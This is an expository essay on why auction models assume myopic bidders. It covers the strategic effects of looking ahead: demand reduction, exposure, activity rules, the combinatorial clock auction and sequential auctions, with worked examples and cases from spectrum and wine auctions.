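# Myopic and Forward-Looking Bidders in Auction Models

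## Why auction models assume that bidders do not look ahead

Economists use auction models to predict who will win and at what price, to infer from bids what bidders were willing to pay, and to compare sets of rules before a government or firm adopts one. These models must assume something about how far ahead bidders look. Many assume that bidders are myopic, meaning that they consider only today's prices, or today's auction, and disregard what follows. Telecom companies that bid for radio spectrum over several weeks have good reason to look further ahead, so the assumption needs to be justified. The justification is fairly good, but it applies to fewer auctions than the assumption's popularity suggests.

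### Valuations, payoffs and auction formats

A bidder's valuation is the most it would pay for an item or bundle of items, and normally only the bidder knows it. The bidder's payoff is its valuation minus the price it pays. For example, a firm that values a licence at $10 million and wins it for $7 million has a payoff of $3 million. A bidder's payoff is zero if it wins nothing and pays nothing.

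In a first-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With bids of 8 and 6, the winner pays 8. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, here 6. A clock auction runs over many rounds. In each round, the auctioneer posts a price for each product, bidders state how many units they want, and the price rises on every product whose demand exceeds supply. If three firms each want one of two identical licences at $5 million, the price rises until one of them drops out. Clock auctions usually have an activity rule, which limits a bidder's later bids according to its earlier ones. In his Nobel lecture, *Auction Research Evolving*, Milgrom (2020) describes the rule he devised for US spectrum auctions. Nobody may bid for more spectrum in one round than in the round before, so bidders can't hold back early on to watch their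 rivals.

A bidder in a first-price auction gains nothing by bidding its full valuation, because its payoff would be zero even if it won. It has to bid less, which is called shading, and the right amount of shading depends on rivals whose valuations it does not know. Economists usually solve this problem by finding a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which no bidder can raise its expected payoff by changing its strategy alone, given its beliefs about the others' valuations. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) solves the simplest case, with two bidders whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the rival bids half its valuation. A bid of b, up to one half, then wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with valuation v expects a payoff of (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2. Each bidder therefore does best by bidding half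 its valuation when the other does the same, so these strategies form an equilibrium. With n such bidders, each bids (n − 1)/n of its valuation, so bidders shade less as competition grows.

### Three meanings of myopia

People use "myopic" to describe at least three habits in bidders: ignoring later rounds or auctions, ignoring how rivals think and react, and failing to learn from experience. Authors often combine these meanings. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), a study of Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz spectrum, calls bidders myopic when they anticipate neither future rounds nor strategic reactions.

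The narrower meaning of "myopic", which concerns only time, is more useful. A myopic bidder maximises its payoff in the current round or auction and ignores the effect on later ones, though it may still be very shrewd about its rivals. A forward-looking bidder also counts its continuation value, the payoff it expects from later rounds or auctions given how the current one ends. In a multi-round auction, a myopic bidder uses straightforward bidding, which means that in each round it demands the bundle with the highest value minus current price. The table compares these bidders with a no-regret learner, who adjusts its bids over time until its average payoff is no worse than that of the best fixed bidding rule in hindsight.

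| Type of bidder | Reasons about rivals | Looks ahead in time | Learns from past auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Bayes–Nash bidder | Yes | No | No |
| Straightforward bidder in a clock auction | No | No | No |
| No-regret learner | No | No | Yes |
| Equilibrium bidder in a full multi-round game | Yes | Yes | No |

As the top row shows, bidders can play an equilibrium and still be myopic. Athey and Haile (2006), in *Empirical Models of Auctions*, a survey of how economists estimate auction models, assume Bayes–Nash equilibrium within each auction and then generally treat the data as a sequence of independent auctions. Their standard bidder considers how its rivals will bid in the current auction but has no later auctions to consider. They treat firms whose capacity carries over from one auction to the next as an extension of this framework.

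### What the assumption buys

The most practical reason for assuming myopia is that forward-looking bidders have too many possible strategies to enumerate. In a clock auction with two bidders and two products, with two blocks of each product for sale, a bidder can ask for zero, one or two blocks of each, so it has nine possible bids in a round. A strategy specifies an opening bid and a reply to every possible sequence of the rival's earlier bids. Over two rounds, that is one opening bid and nine replies, each with nine options, which gives 9¹⁰ or about 3.5 billion strategies. Over three rounds, there are 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 decisions and roughly 7 × 10⁸⁶ strategies.

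Some of these plans could never happen, because the activity rule blocks them or the auction ends first, but many remain. A bidder who opens by asking for all four blocks can still make any of the nine bids in round two, and the auction continues after eight of the nine opening bids its rival could have made. That leaves 9⁸, or about 43 million, two-round plans from a single opening bid, and these are for only one valuation. An equilibrium strategy must include a plan for every valuation the bidder might have, and the modeller has to find plans for both bidders that are best replies to each other.

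Real auctions are far larger than the toy example. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies small clock auctions with learning algorithms as bidders. It cites Canada's 600 MHz auction, with ten bidders and fifteen products, as a realistic size, and notes that the country's 3500 MHz auction had hundreds of products. Jalili Shani and colleagues judge that methods that approximate equilibria by machine learning still cannot handle spectrum auctions on a realistic scale. A straightforward bidder, by contrast, needs nine subtractions per round in the toy example. Even with twelve separate licences, which form 4,095 possible packages (Milgrom 2000, *Putting Auction Theory to Work*), a computer can find the best package immediately.

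Assuming myopia also lets an analyst infer bidders' values from their bids. Suppose licence A costs 4 and licence B costs 3, and a straightforward bidder who wants only one of them asks for A. Then A must be worth at least 1 more to it than B. If the price of A rises to 5 and the bidder switches to B, A is worth at most 2 more. The inference is even more direct in the standard model of a single-item ascending auction, where each bidder knows its own valuation. As Athey and Haile explain, each loser drops out when the price reaches its valuation, and only the winner's valuation stays hidden, because the auction stops before the price reaches it. These inferences are weaker if bidders look ahead, because the bidder who asked for A may have wanted to preserve its right to bid later or to keep a rival guessing.

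Equilibrium models also often give more than one answer. Milgrom gives an example, which he credits to Jeremy Bulow, using the Vickrey auction, a many-item relative of the second-price auction in which each winner pays the lowest bid that would have won its items. Two items are for sale. Bidders 1 and 2 each want only one item and value it at 5. Bidder 3 values the pair at 20 and a single item at nothing. If everyone bids their valuations, bidder 3 wins the pair and pays 10. If bidders 1 and 2 instead bid 100 each, they each win one item and pay nothing, and nobody can gain by deviating. The seller can therefore earn either 10 or nothing with the same bidders and rules, and the modeller has to choose between the equilibria. Straightforward bidding avoids this choice because it yields only one path of prices for given valuations, apart from ties.

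None of these three reasons is evidence that bidders really are myopic. They are reasons why a modeller would like them to be.

### When myopic bidding is optimal

In some auctions a bidder loses nothing by being myopic. The simplest example is a single second-price auction with no later auctions to consider, where the format also removes the need to think about rivals. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, in which case the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding 8 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10, in which case the bidder misses a profit. The bidder should therefore bid 10, whatever the others do. A single first-price auction also has no future to consider, but a bidder who ignores its rivals there will shade its bid by the wrong amount.

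When auctions repeat, the important condition is price-taking: the bidder's current bid has no effect on later prices. Narang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Your Own Objective*, prove a result of this kind for an unusual setting, a data centre in which applications bid for network capacity in a rapid series of second-price auctions. If later prices do not depend on the current bid, they show, the best bid in each round is

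b\* = (gain now if it wins + later payoff if it wins) − (gain now if it loses + later payoff if it loses),

where the later payoffs are expected values, net of the prices the bidder will pay. The idea of the proof is short. Let M be the highest rival bid in the current round. The part of the bidder's total expected payoff that depends on its current bid is the expected value of b\* − M, counted only when the bidder wins. That is exactly the payoff in a single second-price auction for a bidder with valuation b\*, and in such an auction it is best to bid one's valuation. The proof then makes the same replacement in every round, and no replacement lowers the bidder's total.

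Narang and colleagues label the appendix version of this theorem "myopic truthfulness", which is a little misleading, because b\* contains the continuation values. For example, if a buyer needs one unit, values it at 10, and expects a payoff of 3 from tomorrow's auction if it loses today, its best bid today is 7. A price-taking buyer has no motive to manipulate later prices, but it still has a motive to look ahead. Myopic bidding is optimal only if winning now also leaves later payoffs unchanged. A buyer with a limited budget, limited capacity or a need for only one unit does not meet this condition. Buyers also may not be price-takers. In the data centre, an application with no urgent work might overbid early to delay competitors with deadlines, hoping that they will give up and prices will fall. The designers try to prevent this by hiding the prices on individual links and charging only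 when a transfer is complete.

A seller with a single item can safely be myopic even in an auction with many rounds, provided that the price only falls. In 2016–17 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcast rights from television stations to resell the spectrum to mobile carriers. *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2024) simulates the buying side of this incentive auction, which was a reverse clock auction. The FCC offers each station a price for going off the air and lowers the offer round by round. A station that refuses leaves the auction for good and continues to broadcast, perhaps on a new channel. As more stations leave, the remaining channels fill up. Once software can no longer find room for a station without interference, that station's price freezes, and if the auction ends there, the FCC buys the station out at the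 last price the station accepted.

Suppose a station is worth $6 million to its owner and the current offer is $8 million. If the station leaves the auction now, it gains nothing. If it stays, it sells at a profit if its price freezes above $6 million, and at worst it leaves when the offer drops below $6 million, again gaining nothing. Once the offer is below $6 million, staying can only bring a loss. The owner should therefore accept every offer above its valuation and refuse the first one below it, and need not consider later rounds, rivals or the software. Economists call such a strategy obviously dominant because the best result from departing from it is no better than the worst result from following it. The station's own valuation also does not set its price. In an example by Newman and colleagues, the station with the highest valuation leaves first and takes the only channel, so its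 neighbour can no longer fit and the neighbour's price freezes at the first station's valuation.

Two features of the real auction undermine this argument. An owner of several stations could withdraw one early to fill up a channel and so freeze the price of another of its stations at a higher level. A station could also accept a smaller payment to move to a less desirable band, VHF, instead of going off the air. Only 52 per cent of bids to move to the lower VHF band and 13 per cent of bids to move to the upper one succeeded, so a station might have gained by bidding for a VHF place before prices made that its best option. Newman and colleagues still assumed truthful, myopic bidding because nobody knew an equilibrium of the full auction, many observers thought the station owners were unsophisticated, and the team did not know of a more realistic rule that would fit every bidder.

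Their simulations draw valuations for 1,813 eligible stations and compare two sets of auction rules using the same valuations. Leaving out the VHF options raised the FCC's cost by an average of 23 or 32 per cent, depending on which of two valuation models was used. That finding assumes myopic bidding in the part of the auction where myopia may not be optimal. The simulations limited to UHF, the main television band, are more reliable. In those, working through four stages of progressively smaller spectrum targets, as the FCC did, cost roughly 5 or 10 per cent more than starting at the final target. Even these simulations treat each station as a separate bidder, so they don't account for owners with several stations.

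Optimal bidding does not guarantee an optimal outcome, though it came close in this auction. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2017) included a smaller simulation of 218 stations in the north-eastern United States. A clock auction that offered every station the same price removed stations worth only 5 per cent more, on average, than the least valuable set that would have cleared the channels.

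### Good outcomes without good incentives

In ascending auctions, by contrast, straightforward bidding can produce a very good outcome even when it is not in every bidder's interest. Milgrom proved that if all bidders see the licences as substitutes and bid straightforwardly, a simultaneous ascending auction ends with a nearly efficient allocation and prices that nearly balance supply and demand. Licences are substitutes for a bidder if a rise in the price of one never makes the bidder want fewer of the others.

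If a bidder holds the highest bid on licence A and the price of B rises, the bidder still wants A because the licences are substitutes. It therefore never gets stuck with a licence it would rather hand back. When bidding stops, each bidder prefers its bundle, at the final prices, to any other it could get by raising bids by one increment. This gives an inequality for each bidder, comparing the bundle it won with the one it would receive under some other allocation. If every licence has sold, the prices cancel when we add up the inequalities. The total value of the final allocation therefore falls short of the best possible by at most one bid increment per licence, which is a small loss when increments are small.

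The argument fails when licences are complements, worth more together than apart. Suppose a bidder values licences A and B at 2 each but at 10 as a pair. If B becomes too expensive after the bidder has bid 5 for A, the bidder may be left paying 5 for a licence worth 2, a loss of 3. Spectrum economists call this the exposure problem. Milgrom adds that with complements there may be no set of prices at which supply equals demand, however people bid.

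Even when goods are substitutes, the theorem assumes that everyone bids straightforwardly. It compares allocations, but does not compare a bidder's payoff with what it could earn by bidding differently. Milgrom suggests that activity rules encourage small bidders to take prices as given, which is plausible for a firm too small to move a price but much less so for a national carrier. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom 2001) has a stronger result for auctions in which bidders name prices for whole packages. If the goods are substitutes, straightforward bidding is an equilibrium, even if bidders know each other's valuations. But in a package auction, a bidder can raise its offer for a larger package without raising its offer for a smaller one. A clock auction has a single price per product, so a firm that holds out for one more block pushes up the price of every block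 it buys. It may do better by asking for less, which is known as demand reduction.

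## What looking ahead changes within one multi-round auction

A straightforward bidder ignores the effect of its demand on the price it will pay, the risk of winning only part of a bundle, and the bidding rights it may need later. It also ignores what rivals can learn from its bids and how those bids affect the prices rivals pay. Some of these considerations push bids down and others push them up, so a model that assumes straightforward bidding can predict bids that are too high or too low.

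### Demand reduction

Suppose two identical units are for sale at one rising price, and each of two bidders values a first unit at 10 and a second at 8. Straightforward bidders ask for two units each until the price reaches 8, and then both drop to one. The seller earns 16 and each bidder gains 2. If both had asked for one unit at the start, the price would have stayed at 0, and each bidder would have gained 10.

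When the bidders know each other's valuations, this second outcome is an equilibrium. Suppose each bidder plans to ask for one unit at every price up to 10. A bidder cannot gain by departing from this plan. If it asks for nothing, it gains nothing. If it asks for two units and drops to one at some price p, it wins one unit and gains 10 − p, which is less than the 10 it gains by following the plan. To win both units, it has to keep asking for two until its rival drops out at a price of 10, and it then pays 20 for units worth 18.

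Straightforward bidding is also an equilibrium in this example, because a bidder can't get a unit for less than 8 if the rival asks for both units until the price reaches 8. But a bidder who asks for one unit from the start does no worse against such a rival, since the price still climbs to 8 and the payoff is still 2. If the rival also asks for one unit, the payoff rises to 10.

Demand reduction can survive when bidders don't know each other's valuations. In *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) consider a sealed-bid auction of two units in which winners pay the highest losing bid. Each bidder has its own valuation v, the same for both units, drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. Suppose the rival bids its valuation for one unit and zero for the other. If a bidder raises its second bid slightly above b, then per unit of increase it has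 an expected gain of (v − b)/100 from the chance of winning a second unit, and an expected loss of (100 − b)/100 because it pays more whenever it still wins only one. Since v is at most 100, the loss is at least as large as the gain, and the best second bid is zero.

The seller then earns nothing, compared with an expected 66.67 when both bidders bid their valuations. The expected value of the allocation also falls, from 133.33 to 100, because one unit always goes to the bidder who values it less. In the example with valuations of 10 and 8, each bidder wins one unit either way, so only the seller loses.

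The incentive to reduce demand disappears for a bidder who wants only one unit or is too small to move the price. It also disappears under Vickrey pricing, where a bid for a second unit has no effect on the price of the first. Competition weakens the incentive. Ausubel and colleagues cite auctions of sports cards in which demand reduction shrank as the number of bidders grew but did not vanish, and *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) reports a significant decrease with more bidders or more units. In real clock auctions, the incentive also depends on how the auctioneer processes requests to drop units. D'Eon and co-authors studied this effect using learning algorithms as bidders.

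### Demand reduction in the laboratory

In *Bidding Behavior in Multi–Unit Auctions*, Engelmann and Grimm (2007) had students in Berlin and Zürich bid against each other in pairs for two units. Each student valued both units equally, at an amount drawn at random between 0 and 100, and played ten auctions against the same opponent. Ten pairs began with an open auction, in which one price rose until only two requests remained. Another ten began with a sealed-bid auction under the same pricing rule.

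Students in the open auctions gave up their second unit at a price of zero on 33 occasions. In the sealed auctions this happened nine times, all with the same person. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Revenue in the open auctions averaged 69 per cent of what truthful bidding would have produced. In the sealed auctions, where many students bid more than their valuations, it averaged 107 per cent.

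Most pairs did not find the profitable equilibrium. Three of the ten pairs in the open auctions dropped to one unit at a price of zero almost every time. The other students bid roughly truthfully or followed no clear pattern. Once one bidder had given up a unit, the other should have done the same immediately, but did not in 55 per cent of the observable cases.

Because partners stayed together for ten auctions, the three successful pairs may have been returning favours from one auction to the next. Two comparisons suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Engelmann and Grimm also ran an open auction designed by Ausubel, in which a bidder who gives up a unit early makes its rival's unit cheaper but not its own. Students tried to cooperate there too, but soon gave up. Engelmann and Grimm also describe an earlier experiment by Kagel and Levin in which people reduced demand against robots,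 which could not return favours.

The students did not seem to have worked out the equilibrium. Several wrote in questionnaires that they had tried to cooperate, and none referred to equilibrium logic. Those who had played the open auction first carried the habit into their later sealed auctions, where they made 36 second-unit bids of 0 or 1, compared with 13 by students who started with sealed bids. An equilibrium model may therefore predict the behaviour of some bidders who could not have calculated the equilibrium, while describing most of the others badly.

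### Signalling through bids

Engelmann and Grimm attribute the difference between the formats to signalling. In an open auction, a bidder can offer to share the units by dropping one at a price of zero, and its rival can accept by dropping one too. A sealed bid can't serve as an offer because the rival doesn't see it in time to respond.

Signals can also push bids up. In a jump bid, a bidder raises its offer by much more than the minimum, perhaps to convince rivals that it will not give way. Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, cite several theoretical papers that explain jump bids this way.

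Signalling works only if rivals can see the signal. Auctioneers often try to prevent it by publishing only the total demand for each frequency band, as Janssen and Karamychev (2013) describe in *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions*. This gives less protection when few bidders remain. If only two remain, each can subtract its own demand from the total to find exactly what the other asked for.

### Exposure

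When licences are worth more together than apart, a forward-looking bidder has reason to quit before a straightforward one would. In an example by Bulow and colleagues, a bidder values licences A and B at 10 together and at nothing separately. The price needed to win A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the price needed to win B anything from 0 to 6.

Suppose B sells first, while A's price is still 0. A straightforward bidder compares the pair's value of 10 with its current price, which is at most 6, so it always buys B. It then can't recover what it paid for B, and A is worth 10 to it, so it always buys A as well. Its expected payoff is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2, but it loses money 30 per cent of the time. A forward-looking bidder knows that A will cost 5 on average, so it stops bidding for B at 5. This raises its expected payoff to 2.08.

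The bidder can do better still if it can influence which price rises faster. Its best plan, with an expected payoff of 2.53, is to let A reach 6 and B reach 2 and then quit if its rivals are still bidding for both. In that case A will cost 8 on average and B will cost 4, a total of 12 for a pair worth 10. A straightforward bidder would continue, because the pair costs only 8 at that point.

The cable consortium SpectrumCo tried to control prices in this way in a 2006 US spectrum auction. In round 9 it doubled the prices of the large licences covering the Northeast and the West. It wanted to find out, before it had bought too much in between, whether it could win the big coastal cities. It won licences covering 91 per cent of the US population for less than $2.4 billion. The same spectrum would have cost more than $3.5 billion at the prices the large incumbents paid. Bulow and colleagues,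 who advised SpectrumCo, concede that luck helped, so the saving does not measure the value of foresight.

Exposure disappears when licences are substitutes, or when bidders can make all-or-nothing offers for packages. It also shrinks when bidders can predict final prices. In the 2006 auction, the sum of all bids, winning or not, predicted final revenue to within 10 per cent from round 15 onwards, when prices were still 40 per cent below their final level. Bulow and colleagues attribute this to bidders' fixed budgets. The sum of bids was a much less accurate predictor in a later auction of 700 MHz spectrum, where it peaked at $25.6 billion and revenue was $19.6 billion, largely because Google stopped bidding once it had secured a rule it wanted.

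### Keeping the right to bid

Many activity rules assign each licence a number of eligibility points and bar a bidder from bidding for more points than in the previous round. Such a rule can penalise straightforward bidding. Suppose a bidder wants one of two licences: a large one worth 12 that needs 30 points, and a small one worth 6 that needs 10. When the large licence costs 7 and the small one costs 0, the payoffs are 5 and 6, so a straightforward bidder switches to the small one. If the small licence's price then rises to 4, the bidder wants the large one again but no longer has enough points to bid for it.

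A forward-looking bidder might have stayed with the large licence, temporarily accepting a slightly worse payoff to remain eligible for large licences later. It might also bid on licences it does not want, which is known as parking. Bidders' efforts to preserve eligibility therefore raise early demand, and Bulow and colleagues give activity rules as one reason bidding in spectrum auctions often starts on large licences and moves to small ones later.

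The motive disappears when only one product is for sale and each additional unit is worth no more than the last, because a straightforward bidder's demand then never rises with the price. In *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions*, Ausubel and Baranov (2020) judge that point-based rules work well for identical goods and reasonably well for substitutes. In more general settings, they find that the rules are too weak to stop parking but still sometimes prevent straightforward bidding.

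### Raising rivals' payments in the combinatorial clock auction

The combinatorial clock auction, which many governments have used to sell spectrum, is designed to remove both exposure and demand reduction. It starts with a clock stage, which runs like an ordinary clock auction. In the second stage, each bidder submits sealed bids for as many packages as it likes, within limits that depend on its clock bids. The auctioneer then finds the allocation with the highest total from all the bids in both stages, without splitting any package. Each winner pays roughly its Vickrey price, the lowest bid that would have won its package, so its own bids do not set its price.

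A bidder's final bids set its rivals' prices, and *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?* (Levin and Skrzypacz, 2014) shows how much trouble this causes. In the paper's model, two bidders share one divisible good. If the clock stage ends with demand equal to supply, the activity rule permits no final bid that could change the allocation. A bidder's final bids then affect only what the other bidder pays, so a bidder who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to prefer one set of final bids to another.

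A bidder's choice of final bids still matters to its rival. Suppose bidder 1 values the first sliver of the good at a rate of 2 and the last at a rate of 1, and bidder 2 bids in the clock stage as if it had the same valuation. If bidder 2 then raises its final bids to match the valuation its clock bids implied, which Levin and Skrzypacz call being consistent, bidder 1 does best by bidding truthfully and winning half the good. Bidder 2 might instead be "quiet" and leave its clock bids as they were. Those bids are only what it offered to pay for each quantity, which is less than the valuation they implied, so extra units cost bidder 1 less than the clock price. Bidder 1 then does best by winning two-thirds, which requires asking for two-thirds at a clock price of 5/3, where its true demand is one-third.

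Levin and Skrzypacz find an equilibrium for every mixture of quiet and consistent bidding, except when both bidders are completely quiet. If both are consistent, they bid truthfully and the allocation is efficient, but the other equilibria are generally inefficient. When the two bidders are equally quiet and their demand curves have the same slope, the allocation moves towards an equal split and expected revenue falls. These equilibria do not depend on threats, because the strategies do not respond to the rival's bids.

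Janssen and Karamychev give two reasons why telecom firms might prefer their rivals to pay more. A rival that has spent more on licences may find it harder to finance its network, and shareholders judge a bidding team by what competitors paid. This preference would make bidders consistent in the second stage, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate their demand in the first. In the example, bidder 2 can ask for the whole supply until the clock price reaches 1.5 and then drop to half. It still wins half the supply and pays the same total price. But the activity rule now allows it higher final bids, so bidder 1 pays 1.5 for every unit of its share, instead of a price that climbs from 1 to 1.5. If bidder 1 expects this, it asks for less, and demand reduction returns.

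In an example constructed by Janssen and Karamychev, trying to raise rivals' payments more than doubles what each bidder pays. Three identical bidders each win a package worth 40. If all of them bid their valuations, each pays 16.5. If they also want to raise rivals' payments whenever this doesn't affect their own payoff, they prolong the clock stage and then bid for packages that are worthless to them. Each still wins the same package but pays at least 39. The example assumes that bidders know each other's valuations. If they misjudge each other, one of them could win a worthless package and owe 59 or more.

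Bidders in real auctions have behaved in all these ways. In the UK's 2013 sale, Vodafone made final bids on 94 packages, with increments that matched the prices at which it had cut its demand in the clock stage. Telefónica made final bids on six packages and offered very little for anything beyond what it won. In Austria in the same year, three carriers made more than 4,000 final bids, over 65 per cent of them for the largest combinations the rules allowed. They paid €2.01 billion, and Levin and Skrzypacz calculate that they would have paid €765 million if none had made final bids. High valuations could explain those bids only if the carriers valued all the extra spectrum at about the same rate as their last licence.

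A bidder has less reason to push up the price in an ordinary clock auction, because everyone pays the same price and the bidder would also pay more for whatever it wins.

### Can activity rules restore straightforward bidding?

The designers reply that a good activity rule makes straightforward bidding possible and Vickrey-style pricing makes it attractive. Ausubel and Baranov argue in *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction* that the format reduces the incentive for demand reduction. They also concede that its activity rules may be too strict for straightforward bidders and too lax to stop bidders from manipulating each other's prices.

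One proposal replaces points with a rule based on revealed preference, under which all of a bidder's clock bids must be consistent with some fixed set of valuations. Economists use similar conditions to test whether recorded bids were straightforward. The proposed rule allows straightforward bidding, since a straightforward bidder's choices always fit its own valuations. In the example with two licences, the bidder's first choice implies that the large licence is worth at most 7 more to it than the small one, and its wish to return implies that the large licence is worth at least 3 more. Both can be true, so the bidder may go back.

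The rule doesn't necessarily make straightforward bidding attractive, because it only requires bids to fit some valuations, which need not be the true ones. In the first example of this section, a bidder who asks for one unit from the start behaves exactly like a straightforward bidder with no use for a second. No consistency rule can distinguish the two from their bids, so demand reduction remains profitable wherever all units sell at one price.

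Levin and Skrzypacz conclude that the proposal to use an algorithm to fill in final bids from the clock bids would solve only part of the problem in the combinatorial clock auction. Bidders could no longer withhold final bids, but a bidder could still make its rival pay more by consistently exaggerating its own demand in the clock stage.

Changing the format has not removed the difficulty either. In *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction*, Kasberger and Teytelboym (2024) study a newer design that several European countries have used to sell spectrum. They find that its truthful equilibrium is fragile when the limits on how much each bidder may buy differ even slightly, and that sufficiently similar bidders can collude without risk. They propose a different activity rule that would block this collusion.

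## What looking ahead changes across a series of auctions

A buyer who loses an auction today can often bid for something similar tomorrow. A fish processor that wins today may have no freezer space for the next catch, and an advertiser that wins may have no budget left for the next auction. These links between auctions change what a bidder should offer today, but a model with myopic bidders omits them.

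### The opportunity cost of winning

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the item at v. Its continuation value is W if it wins and L if it loses. Winning at price p gives it v − p + W in total, and losing gives it L, so it wants to win whenever p is below v − (L − W). Since its own bid doesn't set the price it pays, its best bid is this break-even price:

b = v − (L − W).

L − W is the opportunity cost of winning, the continuation value the bidder gives up. A myopic bidder treats it as zero. Narang and colleagues' formula for price-taking bidders is the same rule written out in full.

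The sign of L − W determines whether foresight raises or lowers the bid. A buyer who needs only one unit gains nothing from later auctions once it has won, so W is zero and it bids less than its valuation. It lowers its bid further when later auctions are more promising. Chicago Booth's *Strategic Bidding on eBay* reports that Robert Zeithammer found this pattern in eBay data.

Limited capacity also lowers bids. If a processor expects a payoff of 5 from tomorrow's auction with an empty freezer and 2 with a full one, today it should bid 3 less than its valuation. For auctions held at the same time, *An Example of a Multi-Object Auction Game* warns that treating them as independent may be a very crude approximation when bidders have limited capacity or budgets.

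Synergy between licences raises a forward-looking bidder's early bids. Suppose a licence is worth 4 alone, and owning it raises the bidder's expected payoff from tomorrow's auction from 1 to 3. The bidder should then offer up to 6 today, the licence's own value plus the gain of 2. Bidding above 4 carries the exposure risk described earlier.

The rule assumes that today's bid affects the future only through whether the bidder wins. It needs changing if the price paid matters later, as it does with budgets, or if rivals or the seller learn from the bid. A bidder also learns about its rivals by losing, which affects the value of L. A small change in a bid changes who wins only when the bidder is almost tied with its strongest rival, so the bidder should calculate L as if they were tied.

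### Two items and three bidders

Suppose a seller sells two identical items, one after the other, in second-price auctions. Three bidders want one item each, and each bidder's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of the first auction leaves.

No auction follows the second, so both remaining bidders bid their valuations. In the first auction, a myopic bidder also bids its valuation, v. A forward-looking bidder supposes that it is tied with its strongest rival. If it loses, that rival leaves with the first item. The other rival's valuation is below v and equally likely to be anything from 0 to v, so the second item will cost v/2 on average. The bidder therefore expects a payoff of v − v/2 = v/2 from losing. It subtracts this payoff from its valuation and bids v − v/2 = v/2 in the first auction.

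The three valuations average 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, from highest to lowest. With myopic bidders, the price in the first auction is the second-highest valuation. In equilibrium, it is half that valuation. The price in the second auction is the lowest valuation in both cases.

| Expected price | First auction | Second auction | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic bidders | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
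| Equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The myopic model overstates revenue by 50%, but it predicts the right winners, since the two bidders with the highest valuations get the items whether or not bidders look ahead. An analyst who checked only the allocation would miss the revenue error.

A bidder facing myopic rivals also does better by looking ahead. If the strongest rival has a valuation of 0.6 and bids that amount, a bidder with a higher valuation can win the first auction at 0.6, or wait for the second and pay 0.3 on average. The bidder's best plan is to bid zero in the first auction and its valuation in the second. This raises its expected payoff, averaged over all valuations, from 0.17 to 0.25.

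Bidding half one's valuation in the first auction is an equilibrium, but only a weak one. When rivals bid this way, a bidder with valuation v who bids more than v/2 sometimes wins at a price above what it would expect to pay later. Any first bid from 0 to v/2 gives the same expected payoff, because a bidder who bids less than v/2 and loses expects to pay the same price in the second auction. A bidder could therefore skip the first auction without lowering its expected payoff.

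### Why expected prices stay level

The equal prices in the example illustrate a result that Robert Weber published in 1983, which Bernhardt and Scoones summarise in *A Note on Sequential Auctions*. When identical items sell one after another to risk-neutral bidders who have independent private valuations and each want one item, the expected price is the same in every auction. Wang (2006) explains in *The eBay Market as Sequential Second Price Auctions* that two effects cancel. Winners leave, which weakens competition, but the remaining bidders shade their bids less because they have fewer chances left.

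*A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding, II* (Milgrom and Weber 1999, written in 1982) gives the equilibrium bids for any number of items. With k items for sale, a bidder in round j supposes that its valuation ties with the jth highest among all its original rivals, and bids what it would then expect the kth highest rival valuation to be. With n bidders and uniform valuations from 0 to 1, the bid is (n − k)/(n − j) times the bidder's valuation. If five bidders compete for three items, they bid half their valuations in the first round, two-thirds in the second and the full amount in the third.

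The proof treats every price as a forecast of the same number, the highest valuation among the bidders who will win nothing. If the second-highest valuation in the three-bidder example is 0.6, the first price is 0.3. The lowest valuation, which will be the second price, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6, so it also averages 0.3. Prices go up and down, and one direction may be more likely than the other, but the average change from the current price is zero.

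Expected prices should rise from one auction to the next if valuations are affiliated, which means roughly that a high valuation for one bidder makes high valuations for the others more likely. Milgrom and Weber argue that expected prices could not fall in equilibrium. If they did, a bidder could skip the first auction, learn from it, and buy later at a lower expected price.

### Why prices fall in practice

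In real auctions, prices fall more often than they rise. Ashenfelter (1989), in *How auctions work for wine and art*, found that the price of identical bottles in his data was twice as likely to fall from one lot to the next as to rise. Economists call this the declining price anomaly. Graddy and Ashenfelter (2019), in *Art Auctions*, count more than 30 later papers on it and list paintings, condominiums and cattle among the goods affected. They also say that auctioneers know about the pattern and disguise it by selling small lots before large ones, so that the lower price looks like a quantity discount.

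The falls are small, at 0.25 to 1.5 per cent according to Bernhardt and Scoones, whereas the price halves in the example with three myopic bidders. That does not rule out myopia, because the predicted fall shrinks as the number of bidders grows. With n myopic bidders and uniform valuations from 0 to 1, the expected price falls by a fraction 1/(n − 1) between the two auctions, so a fall of 1 per cent would take about 100 bidders, or fewer if their valuations were closer together.

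Prices fell more sharply in November 1981, when Sotheby's auctioned seven identical leases on an RCA communications satellite. The first sold for $14.4 million. Each of the next five sold for less than the one before, down to $10.7 million, and the last sold for $11.2 million. Milgrom and Weber suspect that firms had told their agents to buy one lease if they could get it at or below a set limit. An agent with such an order can fail by paying more than the limit or by missing a lease that sells below it, and can be sure of avoiding both only by bidding up to the limit in every round. The agents with the highest limits then win first, so prices fall. A firm can therefore look myopic because of its instructions to its agent, even if its managers understand that more leases will follow.

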